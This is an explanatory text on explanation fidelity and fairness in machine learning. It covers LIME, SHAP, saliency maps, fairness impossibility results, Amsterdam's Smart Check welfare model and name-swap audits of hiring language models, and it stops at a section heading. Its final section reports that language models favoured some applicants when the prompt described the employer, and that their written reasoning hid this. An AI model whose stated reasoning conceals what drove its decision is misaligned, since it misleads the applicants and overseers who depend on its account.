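Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *Why Should I Trust You?*, introduced LIME with the example of a model that predicts whether a patient has flu. LIME lists the symptoms that counted for and against the prediction. As with the refused loan application, it works from the model's outputs for altered copies of the case, here the patient's record with some symptoms removed at random. Copies that resemble the real patient count for more:

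closeness = e^(−distance² / σ²)

Here σ sets how quickly a copy's influence fades with distance. LIME then finds the weighted sum of symptoms that minimises

the total, over all copies, of closeness × (model's output − sum's output)²

The user limits how many features the sum may contain, so that a person can take it in.

The next table works through an invented case with only two symptoms.

| Symptoms kept | Closeness | Model's probability of flu | LIME's estimate |
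|---|---|---|---|
| Sneezing and headache | 1 | 0.90 | 0.85 |
| Sneezing only | 0.5 | 0.45 | 0.55 |
| Headache only | 0.5 | 0.10 | 0.20 |
| Neither | 0.25 | 0.10 | −0.10 |

The best-fitting sum is −0.10, plus 0.65 for sneezing, plus 0.30 for a headache. LIME's explanation for the doctor would be that sneezing mattered about twice as much as the headache. The estimate is most accurate for the real patient and least accurate for the most distant copy, where it gives an impossible negative probability.

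If anything above 0.5 counts as flu, the model and the sum agree on three of the four rows, so fidelity is 75 per cent. They disagree about a patient who is only sneezing. The model predicts flu only when both symptoms are present, and no sum of separate weights can show this properly. Ribeiro and colleagues accept that a faithful explanation of this form may not exist when a model's behaviour is complicated even near the case being explained.

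An imperfect explanation can still expose a bad model. Ribeiro and colleagues trained a classifier to tell messages about Christianity from messages about atheism, and it was 94 per cent accurate on held-out messages. LIME showed that it relied on words from the message headers, such as "Posting", which appeared in 22 per cent of the training messages. Of those messages, 99 per cent were about atheism. The classifier would probably have failed on text from other sources.

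### Fidelity for different groups

Balagopalan, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *The Road to Explainability is Paved with Bias*, compared fidelity between demographic groups on four datasets. They trained a neural network and a logistic regression on each and explained both with LIME and SHAP. They also approximated each whole model with a readable one, either an additive model or a small decision tree. They calculated fidelity over the people in each group, not over altered copies of one person. The table shows the gaps in fidelity for the neural networks.

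| Prediction | Groups | LIME | Additive model | Small tree |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Income over $50,000 | Two sexes | 20.6 points | 2.4 points | 3.4 points |
| Passing the bar exam | Five racial groups | 12.2 points | 7.3 points | 7.4 points |
| Death in intensive care | Two sexes | 1.4 points | 2.2 points | 2.0 points |
| Reoffending | Two racial groups | 2.4 points | 0.6 points | 2.3 points |

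The bar exam figures are averages over all pairs of groups. LIME's fidelity for the worst-served racial group was 21.4 points below the overall figure. In the income data, fidelity for the worse-served sex was 6.9 points below the overall figure, which is only possible if that sex made up about two thirds of the people. Men, the larger group, therefore had the less faithful explanations. More generally, Balagopalan and colleagues found that the worst-served group was not always a minority.

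The largest gap, 20.6 points on the income data, falls to 3 points when measured by AUC. LIME's estimates apparently ranked people in much the same order as the network did, but often fell on the wrong side of the cut-off between yes and no. That is still a serious failure for someone who wants to know why the bank turned them down.

Dai, Upadhyay and colleagues (2022), in *Fairness via Explanation Quality*, tested whether explanations identify the features the model depends on. They took the five features that an explanation ranked highest, made small random changes to all the others, and measured how much the model's output changed. A large change in output means the explanation left out something important. They tested six explanation methods on two types of model, using data on school students, criminal defendants and German borrowers.

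On this measure, explanation quality differed significantly between groups in 7 of 18 comparisons for neural networks and 4 of 18 for logistic regression. Dai and colleagues also measured other qualities, such as stability and the number of features in an explanation, and found significant differences in 30 of 162 comparisons overall. Chance alone would produce about eight at the usual 5 per cent threshold. The comparisons are not independent because they share data, and a significant difference may still be too small to matter.

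Balagopalan and colleagues found no gap when SHAP used every feature, because its contributions then always add up to the model's output. Dai and colleagues found that SHAP was among the methods most prone to gaps. Both results can be right, since contributions can add up correctly while the five top-ranked features omit something the model is sensitive to. Developers who report "fidelity" therefore have to specify which of these two properties they measured.

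### Causes and attempted remedies

One of several causes of the gaps is that a linear approximation fits some regions of a complicated model better than others, and groups are not spread evenly across those regions. This is consistent with the smaller gaps that both studies generally found for logistic regression. Shortening an explanation can also make it easier to read but less fair, because shorter explanations often had larger gaps. Balagopalan and colleagues found this for LIME, and SHAP's gaps appeared once they restricted the number of features.

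How much the features reveal about group membership also matters. No model in the main experiments received sex or race as an input, but other features often revealed them. When the intensive-care data were reduced to ten features that revealed almost nothing about sex, the gaps fell to 0.6 points or less. However, that model predicted death for only about 3 per cent of patients, so an approximation could almost always agree with it by predicting survival for everyone. Gaps in AUC of up to 6.6 points remained.

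Balagopalan and colleagues tried to improve LIME by fitting it twice, with the second fit giving extra weight to the altered copies that the first got wrong. When the model was a neural network, this narrowed the gaps on three of the four datasets without significantly lowering overall fidelity, but gaps of one or two points sometimes remained. For the small trees, they tried equalising the number of training examples from each group, which mostly did not help and in one case widened the gap.

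Making the underlying model fairer helped more. On the bar exam data, it reduced the small tree's gap from 7.4 points to 0.8. But the fairer network was less accurate overall, and the tree's gap in AUC did not shrink.

The accuracy and stability of explanations are harder to measure for small groups. If a group has 50 people in the test data and the measured fidelity is 80 per cent, the margin of error is about 11 percentage points either way. Ferrara (2026), in *Statistical and Structural Approaches to Algorithmic Fairness*, argues that auditors should treat fairness as a statistical test and say when a group is too small for a conclusion.

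### From uneven explanations to unfair decisions

A model can be equally accurate for two groups and still lead to worse decisions for one of them. Dai and colleagues imagine a diagnostic model that relies on irrelevant facts, such as the name of the hospital. Its explanations for male patients reveal this, so doctors ignore the model and use their own judgement. Its explanations for female patients wrongly point to fever and heart rate, so doctors trust the model.

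In an invented example, a diagnostic model is wrong for 200 of every 1,000 patients among both men and women. Its explanations are faithful for 90 per cent of the men and 60 per cent of the women. Doctors catch 60 per cent of the model's errors when the explanation is faithful and 10 per cent when it is misleading. They therefore catch 110 of the errors for men but only 80 for women, leaving 90 men and 120 women with the wrong diagnosis. A check of the model's error rates would miss this difference because the rates are the same for both groups.

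Too little trust can also cause harm. Cresswell points out that if people trust a model more for some groups than for others, its benefits will be uneven too.

Balagopalan and colleagues simulated how gaps in explanation fidelity between groups affect the decisions of a law school admissions officer who sees a prediction and an explanation. They assumed that a poor explanation lowers the officer's chance of a correct decision from 92.8 to 90 per cent when the model is right, and raises it from 65 to 68 per cent when the model is wrong. In the simulation, large gaps caused over 200 wrong decisions among 60,000 applicants, or about one in 300.

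The effect is small, and the evidence for it is weak. Two of the four percentages come from an experiment with beer reviews, and the other two are the researchers' guesses. The researchers also assume that a poor explanation helps people notice the model's mistakes, whereas in the doctors' example it hides them. In Kim and colleagues' chatbot experiment, a paragraph of supporting detail made wrong answers more persuasive, which suggests that the doctors' example may be closer to the truth. Neither study of fidelity tested real decision-makers, so nobody yet knows how much harm these gaps do.

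Uneven fidelity can also mislead someone checking the model for bias. Balagopalan and colleagues proved that, for the rate of favourable outcomes,

gap in the explanation − gap in the model = explanation's average error for group 1 − its average error for group 2

If a model approves 60 per cent of each of two groups, but its approximation approves 60 per cent of one and 50 per cent of the other, an auditor who relies on the approximation will see a ten-point gap that is not in the model's decisions. The auditor can avoid this error by calculating approval rates from the model's own outputs.

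### Equal outcomes for different reasons

Equal approval rates can also hide unequal treatment. A model might favour women on one feature and penalise them on another, so that the two effects cancel out. Ferrara's proposed test for this, the Equal Treatment Inspector, trains a second model to predict each person's group using only the feature contributions in their explanation. If the predictions are better than chance, Ferrara concludes that the original model treats the groups differently.

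*Fairness of Explanations in Artificial Intelligence (AI)* (Popoola and Sheppard, 2026), a survey of more than 300 publications, uses a narrower standard, under which explanations should follow the same pattern in both groups among people with the same relevant features. For example, if men in the data earn more, income will add more to their scores even when the model uses income in the same way for everyone. The Inspector could detect that as unequal treatment, while the survey's standard would allow it if income is relevant to the decision. Someone has to judge whether income is relevant, because the statistics cannot determine that.

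Popoola and Sheppard also conclude that post-hoc explanations cannot certify that a model reasons fairly, because that requires causal assumptions that the data alone do not supply. Explanations can also conceal a model's use of protected attributes such as race or sex. Finding no difference between groups' explanations is therefore weak evidence of fairness, though finding one is a good reason to investigate. The survey finds no existing measure of whether different groups can understand and act on their explanations equally well, which arguably matters most to a refused applicant.

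### How a simple rule can be worse on both counts

Rudin would use models that people can read instead of explaining opaque ones. But Kleinberg and Mullainathan (2018) argue mathematically in *Simplicity Creates Inequity* that simplicity can reduce fairness. One of their examples is a college that simplifies admissions by ignoring essays.

Suppose 200 applicants have identical grades, and half come from well-funded schools and half from poor ones. A strong essay indicates a student of quality 10, and a weak essay indicates one of quality 4.

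| Schools | Strong essays | Weak essays | Average quality |
|---|---|---|---|
| Well-funded | 60 | 40 | 7.6 |
| Poor | 30 | 70 | 5.8 |

The college has 60 places. The next table compares four ways to fill them, using random choice among applicants whom a rule treats alike.

| Rule | Average quality admitted | Share from poor schools |
|---|---|---|
| Ignore essays | 6.7 | 50% |
| Take strong essays from poor schools first, then ignore essays | 8.1 | 71% |
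| Rank by essay alone | 10 | 33% |
| Ignore essays, but prefer well-funded schools | 7.6 | 0% |

The second rule beats the simple one on both quality and equity. Kleinberg and Mullainathan prove that an improvement like this exists for every simple rule under their assumptions:

- An applicant's quality depends on their features, not on their group.
- The better a combination of features, the more the advantaged group dominates among those who have it.
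- No two different sets of applicants have exactly the same average quality by coincidence.
- A simple rule sorts people by some features, ignores the rest, and gives everyone in the same category that category's average score. Short decision trees work this way.

The proof starts with a category that mixes applicants of different quality. It moves either some good applicants from the disadvantaged group ahead of the others, or some weak applicants from the advantaged group behind them. Either move raises both the average quality and the disadvantaged group's share for some number of available places. Most of the proof shows that at least one such move is always possible without making either measure worse for any other number of places.

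The last row of the table illustrates their other result. A college that reads essays learns nothing more about quality from an applicant's school. If it ignores the essays, the school becomes a clue to the missing information, so even a college that cares only about quality has a reason to discriminate. Kleinberg and Mullainathan cite a field experiment by Agan and Starr on laws that stop employers from asking about criminal records. Racial disparities in interview callbacks grew after the laws took effect, perhaps because employers used race as a substitute for the missing answer.

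This is a weaker argument against readable models than the paper's title suggests. Using all the information, as in the third row, raises quality but lowers the share from poor schools. The rule that does better on both measures favours the disadvantaged group explicitly, which the law may forbid when the group is defined by race or sex. Kleinberg and Mullainathan reply that colleges and employers can often consider other kinds of disadvantage, such as where someone lives.

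The theorem also gives no minimum size for the improvement and does not account for the benefit of finding a dangerous rule like the one about asthma. It does not cover the pneumonia model, which uses all 46 features and is still readable. Developers should therefore be much more cautious about discarding features than about choosing a readable form.

### Explanations that change when the image barely does

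Image classifiers are often explained with saliency maps, which typically highlight the pixels where a tiny change would most affect the score of the predicted class. Ghorbani, Abid and Zou (2017) showed in *Interpretation of Neural Networks is Fragile* that two images can look identical and receive the same label but have very different maps. They tested three ways of making the maps on 512 photographs that a network had classified correctly. For each photograph, they searched for a slight alteration that would change the map as much as possible without changing the label. In their examples, the highlighted area moved from the object to parts of the picture that no person would consider important.

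A small change to an image can reverse the explanation of a model's output without changing the output. Suppose a model scores a two-pixel image as three times the larger pixel value. If the pixels are 0.51 and 0.50, the score is 1.53 and only the first pixel affects it. If they are 0.50 and 0.51, the score is still 1.53, but only the second pixel affects it. Deep networks have a great many points where a small change in the input switches which pixels affect the output.

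In this example both maps are correct, so the instability comes from the model and not from the explanation method. It is still a problem for a doctor who uses the map to decide where to take a biopsy. Ghorbani and colleagues warn that an attacker could redirect the doctor's attention without anyone noticing, because the diagnosis stays the same. Ordinary robustness tests would not catch this because they check only the label.

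LIME's explanations can also vary because it chooses its altered copies at random. *Why Should You Trust My Explanation?* (2019) warns users not to overlook this uncertainty. In the experiments by Dai and colleagues, however, five of the six methods, including LIME, usually gave similar explanations when repeated for the same person. Running the method several times is an easy way to check whether its explanations vary.

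### Robust models with clearer explanations

Robustness and explainability can also support each other. Tsipras and colleagues noticed that adversarially trained classifiers had saliency maps that people found easier to interpret. An ordinary network's map of a dog often looks like scattered dots, while a robust network's map tends to show the dog's outline. This may be because adversarial training stops a network from using fragile clues that mean nothing to people.

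*On the Connection Between Adversarial Robustness and Saliency Map Interpretability* (2019) found the same pattern in robust networks more generally, and showed that the connection is exact for linear models. If a linear model gives an image x the score w·x and decides by whether the score is positive, its saliency map is simply w, and the distance from the image to the decision boundary is

distance = |w·x| / length of w

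Among images of equal overall brightness, those an attacker has to change most are the ones whose maps resemble them most closely. This connection is looser in neural networks, and it weakens as the network becomes less linear.

Training against larger changes seems to help more. *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Large Perturbations* (2020) reports that it produced maps more tightly concentrated on the main object. Developers can also train for stable explanations directly. *Certifiably Robust Interpretation in Deep Learning* (2019) describes a method that penalises a model when a small alteration to an image changes its map. On handwritten digits, this made the maps more stable and clearer. Training models to have more interpretable maps may also make them more robust, and *On Saliency Maps and Adversarial Robustness* (2020) mentions attempts to do this.

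Most of this evidence depends on people finding the maps clearer, which does not prove that they understand the model better or notice its mistakes sooner. Adversarial training also lowers accuracy on ordinary images. The case for it is strongest in a system that has to withstand attack anyway, such as one that checks faces at a border, because the clearer explanations then require no further loss of accuracy.

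## Amsterdam's welfare fraud model

Amsterdam spent several years building Smart Check, an algorithm for deciding which welfare applications to investigate. The city chose a readable model, tested it for bias and corrected the bias it found. In a 2023 trial on real applicants, the model wrongly flagged women and Dutch citizens more often than men and foreigners, roughly the reverse of its original bias, and the city stopped the project.

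The case is unusually well documented because the city gave journalists its code, internal documents and several versions of the model. The investigative newsroom Lighthouse Reports published a statistical analysis, and the Pulitzer Center's *Inside Amsterdam's High-Stakes Experiment To Create Fair Welfare AI* (2025) follows the officials and their critics.

### How Smart Check chose applications

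Dutch officials had good reason to be careful. Over six years, the national authorities had used an algorithm to look for fraud in childcare benefits and wrongly accused nearly 35,000 parents, most of them migrants or the children of migrants. The government resigned over it in 2021.

In Amsterdam, a caseworker screens each welfare application and sends suspicious ones to investigators, who can demand bank records, summon applicants and visit their homes unannounced. More than half of these investigations find nothing wrong. With its Smart Check model, the city wanted fewer investigations, a higher share of them ending in rejection, and less bias than its caseworkers showed. According to Trouw's *Amsterdam Wanted To Use AI To Make Social Assistance Fairer* (2025), the main purpose was to keep vulnerable people out of debt, since anyone who receives too much has to pay it back. The city projected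 that the model would save €2.4 million a year and spare up to 125 people from debt collectors.

The city used an explainable boosting machine, which, like the pneumonia model, adds up a separate score for each feature. It had 15 features, including past benefits, total assets and the number of addresses on file. The designers left out gender, nationality and age, and also postcodes, which can reveal ethnicity. They trained the model on 3,400 past investigations, treating city employees' conclusions as the correct answers. An application that scored above 0.56 counted as "investigation-worthy".

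A flag did not by itself stop anyone's benefits. One employee checked whether the flagged application needed investigating, a second investigated, and a third made the decision, according to *Researchworthiness*, an entry in the Algorithm Register, the official Dutch list of government algorithms.

### The welfare recipients' council

In the autumn of 2021 the city presented its plan to the Participation Council, an advisory body of up to 15 benefit recipients and advocates. After two more meetings, the council advised the city in March 2022 to stop. According to Openresearch.amsterdam, the city's research platform, the council had three objections. It considered it discriminatory to treat features such as year of birth as signs of fraud. It objected to the use of algorithms on citizens without transparency or democratic control. It also thought the city was processing too much personal data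 to find a small number of irregularities. In its letter, the council said that only about 3 per cent of applications were fraudulent.

The city removed age and some other variables, took more care to show that it was using personal data responsibly, and continued the project. Its data protection officer and the consulting firm Deloitte, among others, had approved it.

These changes addressed the complaint about particular variables, but no choice of variables could have addressed the complaint that scoring every applicant was disproportionate. If 3 applications in 100 are fraudulent, scoring all of them means examining 97 honest people to find three dishonest ones, however fair the score. Paul de Koning, who managed the pilot, doubts that the council would ever have supported Smart Check. He is probably right, since council members objected to the project itself.

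### A first model that was biased against both groups

In May 2022 the city tried the model on applications from the previous year. Experts reinvestigated the ones it flagged, with no consequences for the applicants. The model wrongly flagged people with a non-Western nationality almost twice as often as people with a Western one, and men 14 per cent more often than women. *The Fairness Handbook* (2022), which the City of Amsterdam published in the same month, attributes such biases mostly to the use of sensitive information such as age or gender. Smart Check was biased even though it used neither.

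The city also checked its caseworkers for bias, which few organisations do before they introduce an algorithm. The caseworkers had the opposite bias, and wrongly flagged women and Dutch nationals more often.

How biased the first model looks depends on the measure. Lighthouse Reports published these figures for people with and without Dutch nationality.

| Measure | Dutch | Non-Dutch |
|---|---|---|
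| Share of all applicants flagged | 34.58% | 53.04% |
| False positive share: wrongful flags as a share of all applicants | 13.70% | 17.68% |
| False positive rate (FPR): share flagged among those not worth investigating | 25.86% | 43.88% |
| False discovery rate (FDR): share of flags that were wrong | 39.60% | 33.33% |

The model was biased against non-Dutch applicants by the first three measures. A non-Dutch applicant who had done nothing wrong had a 44 per cent chance of being flagged, compared with 26 per cent for a Dutch applicant. The model was biased against Dutch applicants by the last measure, because their flags were more likely to be mistakes. The threshold was 0.56 for everyone, so Dutch applicants did not face a stricter standard. But a Dutch applicant under investigation could fairly complain that the city had weaker grounds for investigating them than it had for non-Dutch applicants.

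The city chose to equalise the false positive share, so that each group would carry the same burden of needless investigations. It thought the false discovery rate put too much weight on efficiency. The choice was defensible but more lenient than it sounds, because the share is calculated over everyone in the group, including those who did make errors. The published figures imply that 47 per cent of Dutch applicants and 60 per cent of non-Dutch applicants were worth investigating. (For the Dutch, 13.70 divided by 25.86 gives 53 per cent who were not.) If the model wrongly flagged 14 per cent of each group, it would still flag 26 per cent of the blameless Dutch applicants and 35 per cent of the blameless non-Dutch applicants.

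### Why the measures cannot all be equal

The conflict follows from how the measures are defined. Take a group of N people and let p be its base rate, here the share who are worth investigating. The true positive rate (TPR) is the share of those people whom the model flags, so

correct flags = TPR × p × N

If 36 per cent of flags are wrong, there are 36 wrong flags for every 64 correct ones. In general there are FDR/(1 − FDR) wrong flags for each correct one:

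wrong flags = [FDR/(1 − FDR)] × TPR × p × N

The false positive rate is the number of wrong flags divided by the number of people not worth investigating, which is (1 − p) × N. Therefore

FPR = [p/(1 − p)] × [FDR/(1 − FDR)] × TPR

Suppose the city wanted flags to be equally reliable for both groups, with an FDR of 36 per cent, and to catch half of the problem applications in each. The table shows the result for 1,000 people in each group.

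| | Dutch | Non-Dutch |
|---|---|---|
| Worth investigating | 470 | 600 |
| Correct flags (TPR of 50%) | 235 | 300 |
| Wrong flags (FDR of 36%) | 132 | 169 |
| Not worth investigating | 530 | 400 |
| FPR | 25% | 42% |

The non-Dutch group has more wrong flags because it has more correct ones, and the wrong flags fall on fewer blameless people. Two groups with different base rates but the same FDR and TPR must have different FPRs, unless the model makes no wrong flags or no correct ones.

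*Fair prediction with disparate impact* (Chouldechova, 2017) used an equivalent formula to explain a dispute about the rearrest tool COMPAS. Journalists at ProPublica had found that black defendants who did not reoffend were nearly twice as likely as white ones to be rated high-risk. Northpointe, the company behind COMPAS, replied that a high-risk rating was equally reliable for both groups, and both claims were correct. In the data, 51 per cent of black defendants and 39 per cent of white defendants reoffended, so a tool that satisfied Northpointe's test could not have the same false positive rate and the same false negative rate for both groups.

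Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2016), in *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores*, proved a similar result for the scores themselves. They considered three conditions:

- Among people with a score of 0.6, 60 per cent should turn out to be positive cases, in each group separately.
- People who are positive cases should have the same average score in both groups.
- People who are negative cases should also have the same average score in both groups.

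A scoring method can meet all three only if it predicts perfectly or the base rates are equal. The proof doesn't depend on how the scores are produced, so it applies to caseworkers as well as algorithms.

### Narrowing several gaps at once

The theorems rule out making every gap zero, but they don't prevent a developer from narrowing several gaps together. Lighthouse Reports overstates the mathematics when it compares the problem to a game of whack-a-mole, in which reducing bias by one definition always increases it by another.

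The example with an FDR of 36 per cent shows this. It eliminates the gaps of 6 points in FDR and 15 points in TPR in the city's first model, and narrows the gap in the share of people flagged from 18 points to 10 and the gap in FPR from 18 to 17. Such a model may have been impossible with the city's 15 features, because it would have to catch more of the problem applications from Dutch citizens with fewer wrong flags. It would also catch fewer of the problem applications from foreigners. But those are limits of the data and the model, and better data might remove them.

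Small differences may also be acceptable. *The Possibility of Fairness* (Bell, Bynum and colleagues, 2023) showed that if developers tolerate a small gap on each fairness measure, many models can meet several supposedly incompatible standards, even when base rates differ moderately. It confirmed this on five real datasets and found that it was often easier when an organisation could select only a few people, such as a city with few investigators. *Pushing the limits of fairness impossibility* (Hsu, Nandy and Mazumder, 2022) adjusted models' outputs to improve three conflicting fairness measures at once, with little loss of performance.

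In Amsterdam, a tolerance of five percentage points might have been enough. If the FDR were 39 per cent for Dutch applicants and 34 per cent for others, and the TPR were 40 and 35 per cent, the formula would give FPRs of about 23 and 27 per cent. The first model could perhaps have come close to these rates by flagging fewer people, but it would then have missed more than half of the problem applications in each group.

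However, the city might have needed a separate threshold for each nationality, which could itself be discriminatory. *Onderzoeksrapport Algoritmes en Discriminatie* (2026), a Dutch research report, finds that lawyers and data scientists often still can't tell how far statistical measures of fairness overlap with the legal test for discrimination.

### Reweighting the old investigations

The city instead corrected its training data with a method called reweighting, which makes some past cases count for more than others. Ionescu, Hernandez and colleagues (2026), in *Reweighting is not Harmless*, give the standard formula, from earlier work by Kamiran and Calders:

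weight = (share of people in the group × share of people with the label) / share of people with both

The numerator is how common the combination would be if group and label were unrelated, and the denominator is how common it is in the data. In an invented set of 1,000 cases, half are worth investigating.

| Nationality | Worth investigating | People | Weight | People × weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
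| Western | Yes | 270 | 1.11 | 300 |
| Western | No | 330 | 0.91 | 300 |
| Non-Western | Yes | 230 | 0.87 | 200 |
| Non-Western | No | 170 | 1.18 | 200 |

The training algorithm multiplies each person's loss by their weight. Weighting changes the share of people worth investigating from 45 per cent of the Western group and 57.5 per cent of the non-Western group to 50 per cent of each. This makes the model less likely to score features associated with non-Western nationality as risky.

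The city wanted to equalise wrongful flags, but the reweighting formula does not include them. Reweighting makes the two groups look equally risky, which pushes the model towards flagging both at the same rate. Ionescu and colleagues simulated this in medicine, with a condition that affected 13.5 per cent of a minority group and 10 per cent of the majority. Reweighting added 6 percentage points to the share of minority cases that models missed. About three quarters of the apparent gain in fairness came from this increase. Overall accuracy hardly changed, so a developer who checked only accuracy would not have noticed the extra missed cases. A missed illness is bad for the patient, whereas a welfare applicant whom the model misses avoids an investigation but may end up with the kind of debt the city wanted to prevent.

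The simulations assume that the labels are correct. If Amsterdam's caseworkers had been too quick to mark foreigners' applications as suspicious, reweighting could have corrected a real error in the data. The city's records could not show whether the caseworkers had done this.

The correction worked by the city's own measure, as the reweighted model wrongly flagged almost equal shares of Western and non-Western applicants. In internal tests, it was also 20 per cent more accurate than caseworkers. However, Lighthouse Reports found that the gap in FDR grew substantially. The original model had also wrongly flagged full-time parents more often than other people, and that gap widened after reweighting. The correction therefore involved a trade-off, though it was not mathematically inevitable.

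Hans de Zwart, a digital rights advocate who advised the city informally, warned that the correction might not protect people who belonged to two groups, such as migrant women. Suppose there are 100 people in each of four groups, and the model wrongly flags 20 Dutch men, 10 Dutch women, 10 migrant men and 20 migrant women. Comparisons by nationality and by gender would both show no disparity, with 30 wrongful flags on each side, even though migrant women get twice as many as migrant men.

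Reweighting can cover combinations of groups, but each added characteristic leaves fewer cases per weight. One characteristic with two values needs four weights under the rule in *Evolved Sample Weights for Bias Mitigation* (2025), and three such characteristics need 16. With 16 weights, Amsterdam's 3,400 cases would average about 210 per weight, and some combinations would have far fewer. *Fairness in Machine Learning* (2020), a survey, adds that reweighting makes the process less transparent. Anyone reading Smart Check's 15 curves would see the corrected scores, but not that some past cases had been given more weight than others.

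### The pilot and the decision to stop

The live pilot ran from June to August 2023, according to Lighthouse Reports, though the city's pages give April as the start. The model scored nearly 1,600 applications, and this time a flag could lead to an investigation.

The model now wrongly flagged women 22 per cent more often than men, and Dutch nationals more often than foreigners. It also led to more investigations, although the city had wanted fewer, and was hardly better than caseworkers at finding applications that deserved one. Openresearch.amsterdam reports instead that the model appeared to perform better than the old method, with fewer false positives, and that the bias analysis was inconclusive. Neither assessment is very certain, because the model fully replaced the old screening during the pilot and the city had no caseworker decisions from the same months to compare it with.

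De Koning's team wanted about 12 more months of testing. But it could not rule out that the model discriminated, and in early November de Zwart formally recommended ending the project. Later that month Rutger Groot Wassink, the official in charge of social affairs, stopped the pilot. Smart Check had cost roughly €500,000, plus €35,000 for Deloitte.

### Why the bias may have reversed

Nobody has established the cause. One suspect is the training data, which came from people whom the city had already chosen to investigate. More than half of those cases were worth investigating, whereas caseworkers flagged only about 7 per cent of people on welfare. This difference alone could make the threshold far too low. A score of 0.56 means odds of 56 to 44, or 1.27 to 1. If half of the training cases but only 7 per cent of live applications are worth investigating, and nothing else differs, the true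 odds at that score are

1.27 × 7/93 = 0.096

or a probability of about 9 per cent. To flag only people with at least a 56 per cent chance of a real problem, the city would have needed a threshold of about 0.94. Lighthouse Reports also suspects that the threshold was too low, and notes that the city could easily have raised it.

The old cases could also explain why the caseworkers and the first model had opposite biases. Suppose there are 1,000 Dutch and 1,000 foreign applicants, with 70 in each group who are worth investigating. Caseworkers find all of them, but also investigate 80 blameless Dutch people and 47 blameless foreigners. In their records, 47 per cent of the Dutch cases and 60 per cent of the foreign ones are worth investigating, which matches the published figures. A model trained on those records would rate foreigners as higher risk, although the two groups are equally honest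 and the caseworkers were harder on the Dutch.

A low threshold would produce too many flags, but it doesn't by itself explain why they fell on different groups. Distribution shift might explain that. Smart Check never used nationality as a feature, so reweighting could help foreigners only indirectly, by changing the scores for features that were more common among them. If foreigners in the old data had more addresses on file, for example, the correction would lower the score for having many addresses. If Dutch applicants had just as many by the summer of 2023, that change would no longer help foreigners in particular. Like accuracy, fairness measured on old applications may not hold for new ones. *ABCinML* (2022) proposes recalculating the weights for each new batch of data, which might have helped, although it needs reliable labels for every batch.

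Amsterdam's labels were not very reliable. The city admitted that deciding what counted as "investigation-worthy" was partly subjective. Unreliable labels affect the measurement of bias as well as the training, because a flag counts as wrong only if an employee says so. Suppose 40 of every 100 flags in each group are truly wrong, but staff recognise 36 of them for Dutch applicants and only 28 for foreigners. The records will then show a bias against the Dutch, although the real problem is that staff confirm too many wrong flags on foreigners. The pilot's biases had the same direction as the caseworkers', which fits this explanation but doesn't prove it.

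Chance may have contributed too. Suppose the pilot covered 800 men and 800 women, and the model wrongly flagged 80 of the men and 98 of the women. The women's rate is about 22 per cent higher, but the difference is only 2.25 percentage points, with a margin of error of about 3 points. If the model wrongly flagged twice as many people of each sex, the difference would only just exceed the margin. A pilot of this size could detect a severe bias but would leave the city unsure about a moderate one.

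The low threshold best explains the extra investigations. Chance could account for much of the gap between men and women, but it is a less convincing explanation for the new nationality gap, which Lighthouse Reports describes as substantial. A change in the applicants or inconsistent labels seem more likely to explain that gap.

### What outsiders could check

The readable model made some criticism possible before the pilot began. The Participation Council could object to the use of year of birth because the city had told it which variables the model used. The journalists could invent an applicant and see how each of the 15 features changed the score. Lighthouse Reports had fought for more than a year to get similar material in other investigations, but Amsterdam complied with its request immediately.

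Some of this was due to the city's openness rather than the model's form. The evidence of bias came from comparing flags with the results of investigations, which works equally well for a model nobody can read. The curves could show how the number of addresses affected a score, but not how many addresses the next summer's applicants would have, or whether a past investigator had judged a case fairly. Doctors knew enough medicine to spot the asthma rule, but nobody has comparable knowledge of how the number of addresses on file relates to welfare errors.

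Explainability also couldn't give outsiders the results of the investigations, because European data protection law prevented the city from sharing individual records. Lighthouse Reports' *The Limits of Ethical AI* describes the solution. The journalists wrote tests, city officials ran them on the real data, and the city sent back totals for each group. Other governments could copy this method, but it has several weaknesses:

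- The journalists had to trust that the city reported the totals correctly, though they saw no sign that it hadn't.
- The city could not reproduce its original division of cases into training and test data.
- The figures for the reweighted model differ from those in the city's own bias report by more than rounding, although they support the same conclusions.
- The totals cover one characteristic at a time, so they can't show whether de Zwart was right about migrant women.

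The false positive rate is also less certain than the false discovery rate. Experts rechecked the applications that the model flagged in the first test, but the figures for the rest rely on caseworkers' judgement. If the caseworkers missed problems in one group more often than in the other, the estimated base rates of 47 and 60 per cent would be wrong too.

### Going back to caseworkers

When the city stopped the pilot, it went back to a process that its own analysis had found biased against women and Dutch nationals. Loek Berkers, a data scientist who worked on Smart Check, objects that cancelling it felt like making no decision but was a decision to return to that process. Amsterdam promised a report on bias among its caseworkers but has postponed it several times. Anke van der Vliet, a long-standing member of the Participation Council, agrees that the old process discriminates and says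 the council had always said so.

The city might have done better to repeat the setup of the first test, in which the model scored applications in the background while caseworkers made the decisions. With a higher threshold and a few thousand more cases, the city could have learned whether the new bias was real without exposing anyone to a wrongful investigation. For a fair comparison, experts would also have had to recheck some applications that neither the model nor the caseworkers had flagged.

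That would not have satisfied the critics who think a city should not score welfare applicants for suspicion at all. De Zwart suggested building an algorithm to find people who are entitled to benefits but haven't applied. It could still make more mistakes about one group than another, but a person flagged by mistake would get an unnecessary letter rather than be investigated.

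## Language models that screen job applicants

Amsterdam could find out whether a flag was wrong by investigating the applicant, but an employer rarely learns whether a rejection was wrong, because nobody sees how the rejected applicant would have done the job. Researchers therefore change only the name on an application and check whether the decision changes. In 2025, researchers using this test found that several language models treated applicants almost equally when the prompt was simple, but favoured black and female applicants when it also described the employer. Instructions against bias did not prevent this, and the models' written reasoning did not reveal it. Editing the models' internal calculations removed most of the gap. Some later audits have found much smaller gaps, or none.

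### Two applications that differ only in a name

Economists designed the test for human employers. In an American experiment published in 2004, Bertrand and Mullainathan sent employers fictitious résumés. Those with names typical of white Americans received about 50 per cent more calls than those with names typical of black Americans. The method is easier to use with a language model, because a researcher can submit both versions of an application separately and the first does not affect the model's response to the second.

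If both versions get the same decision, the pair adds nothing to the measured gap. Let b be the number of pairs in which only the white-named version gets an interview, c the number in which only the black-named version does, and n the total number of pairs. Then

gap = (b − c) / n

Suppose an audit of 1,000 pairs finds b = 60 and c = 40. The gap is 2 percentage points, and its margin of error, about 2√(b + c)/n, is also 2 points, so the gap could just about be chance. The name changed the decision in 100 pairs, 60 in one direction and 40 in the other, but the gap reflects only the net difference of 20.

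### How a description of the employer brought the gap back

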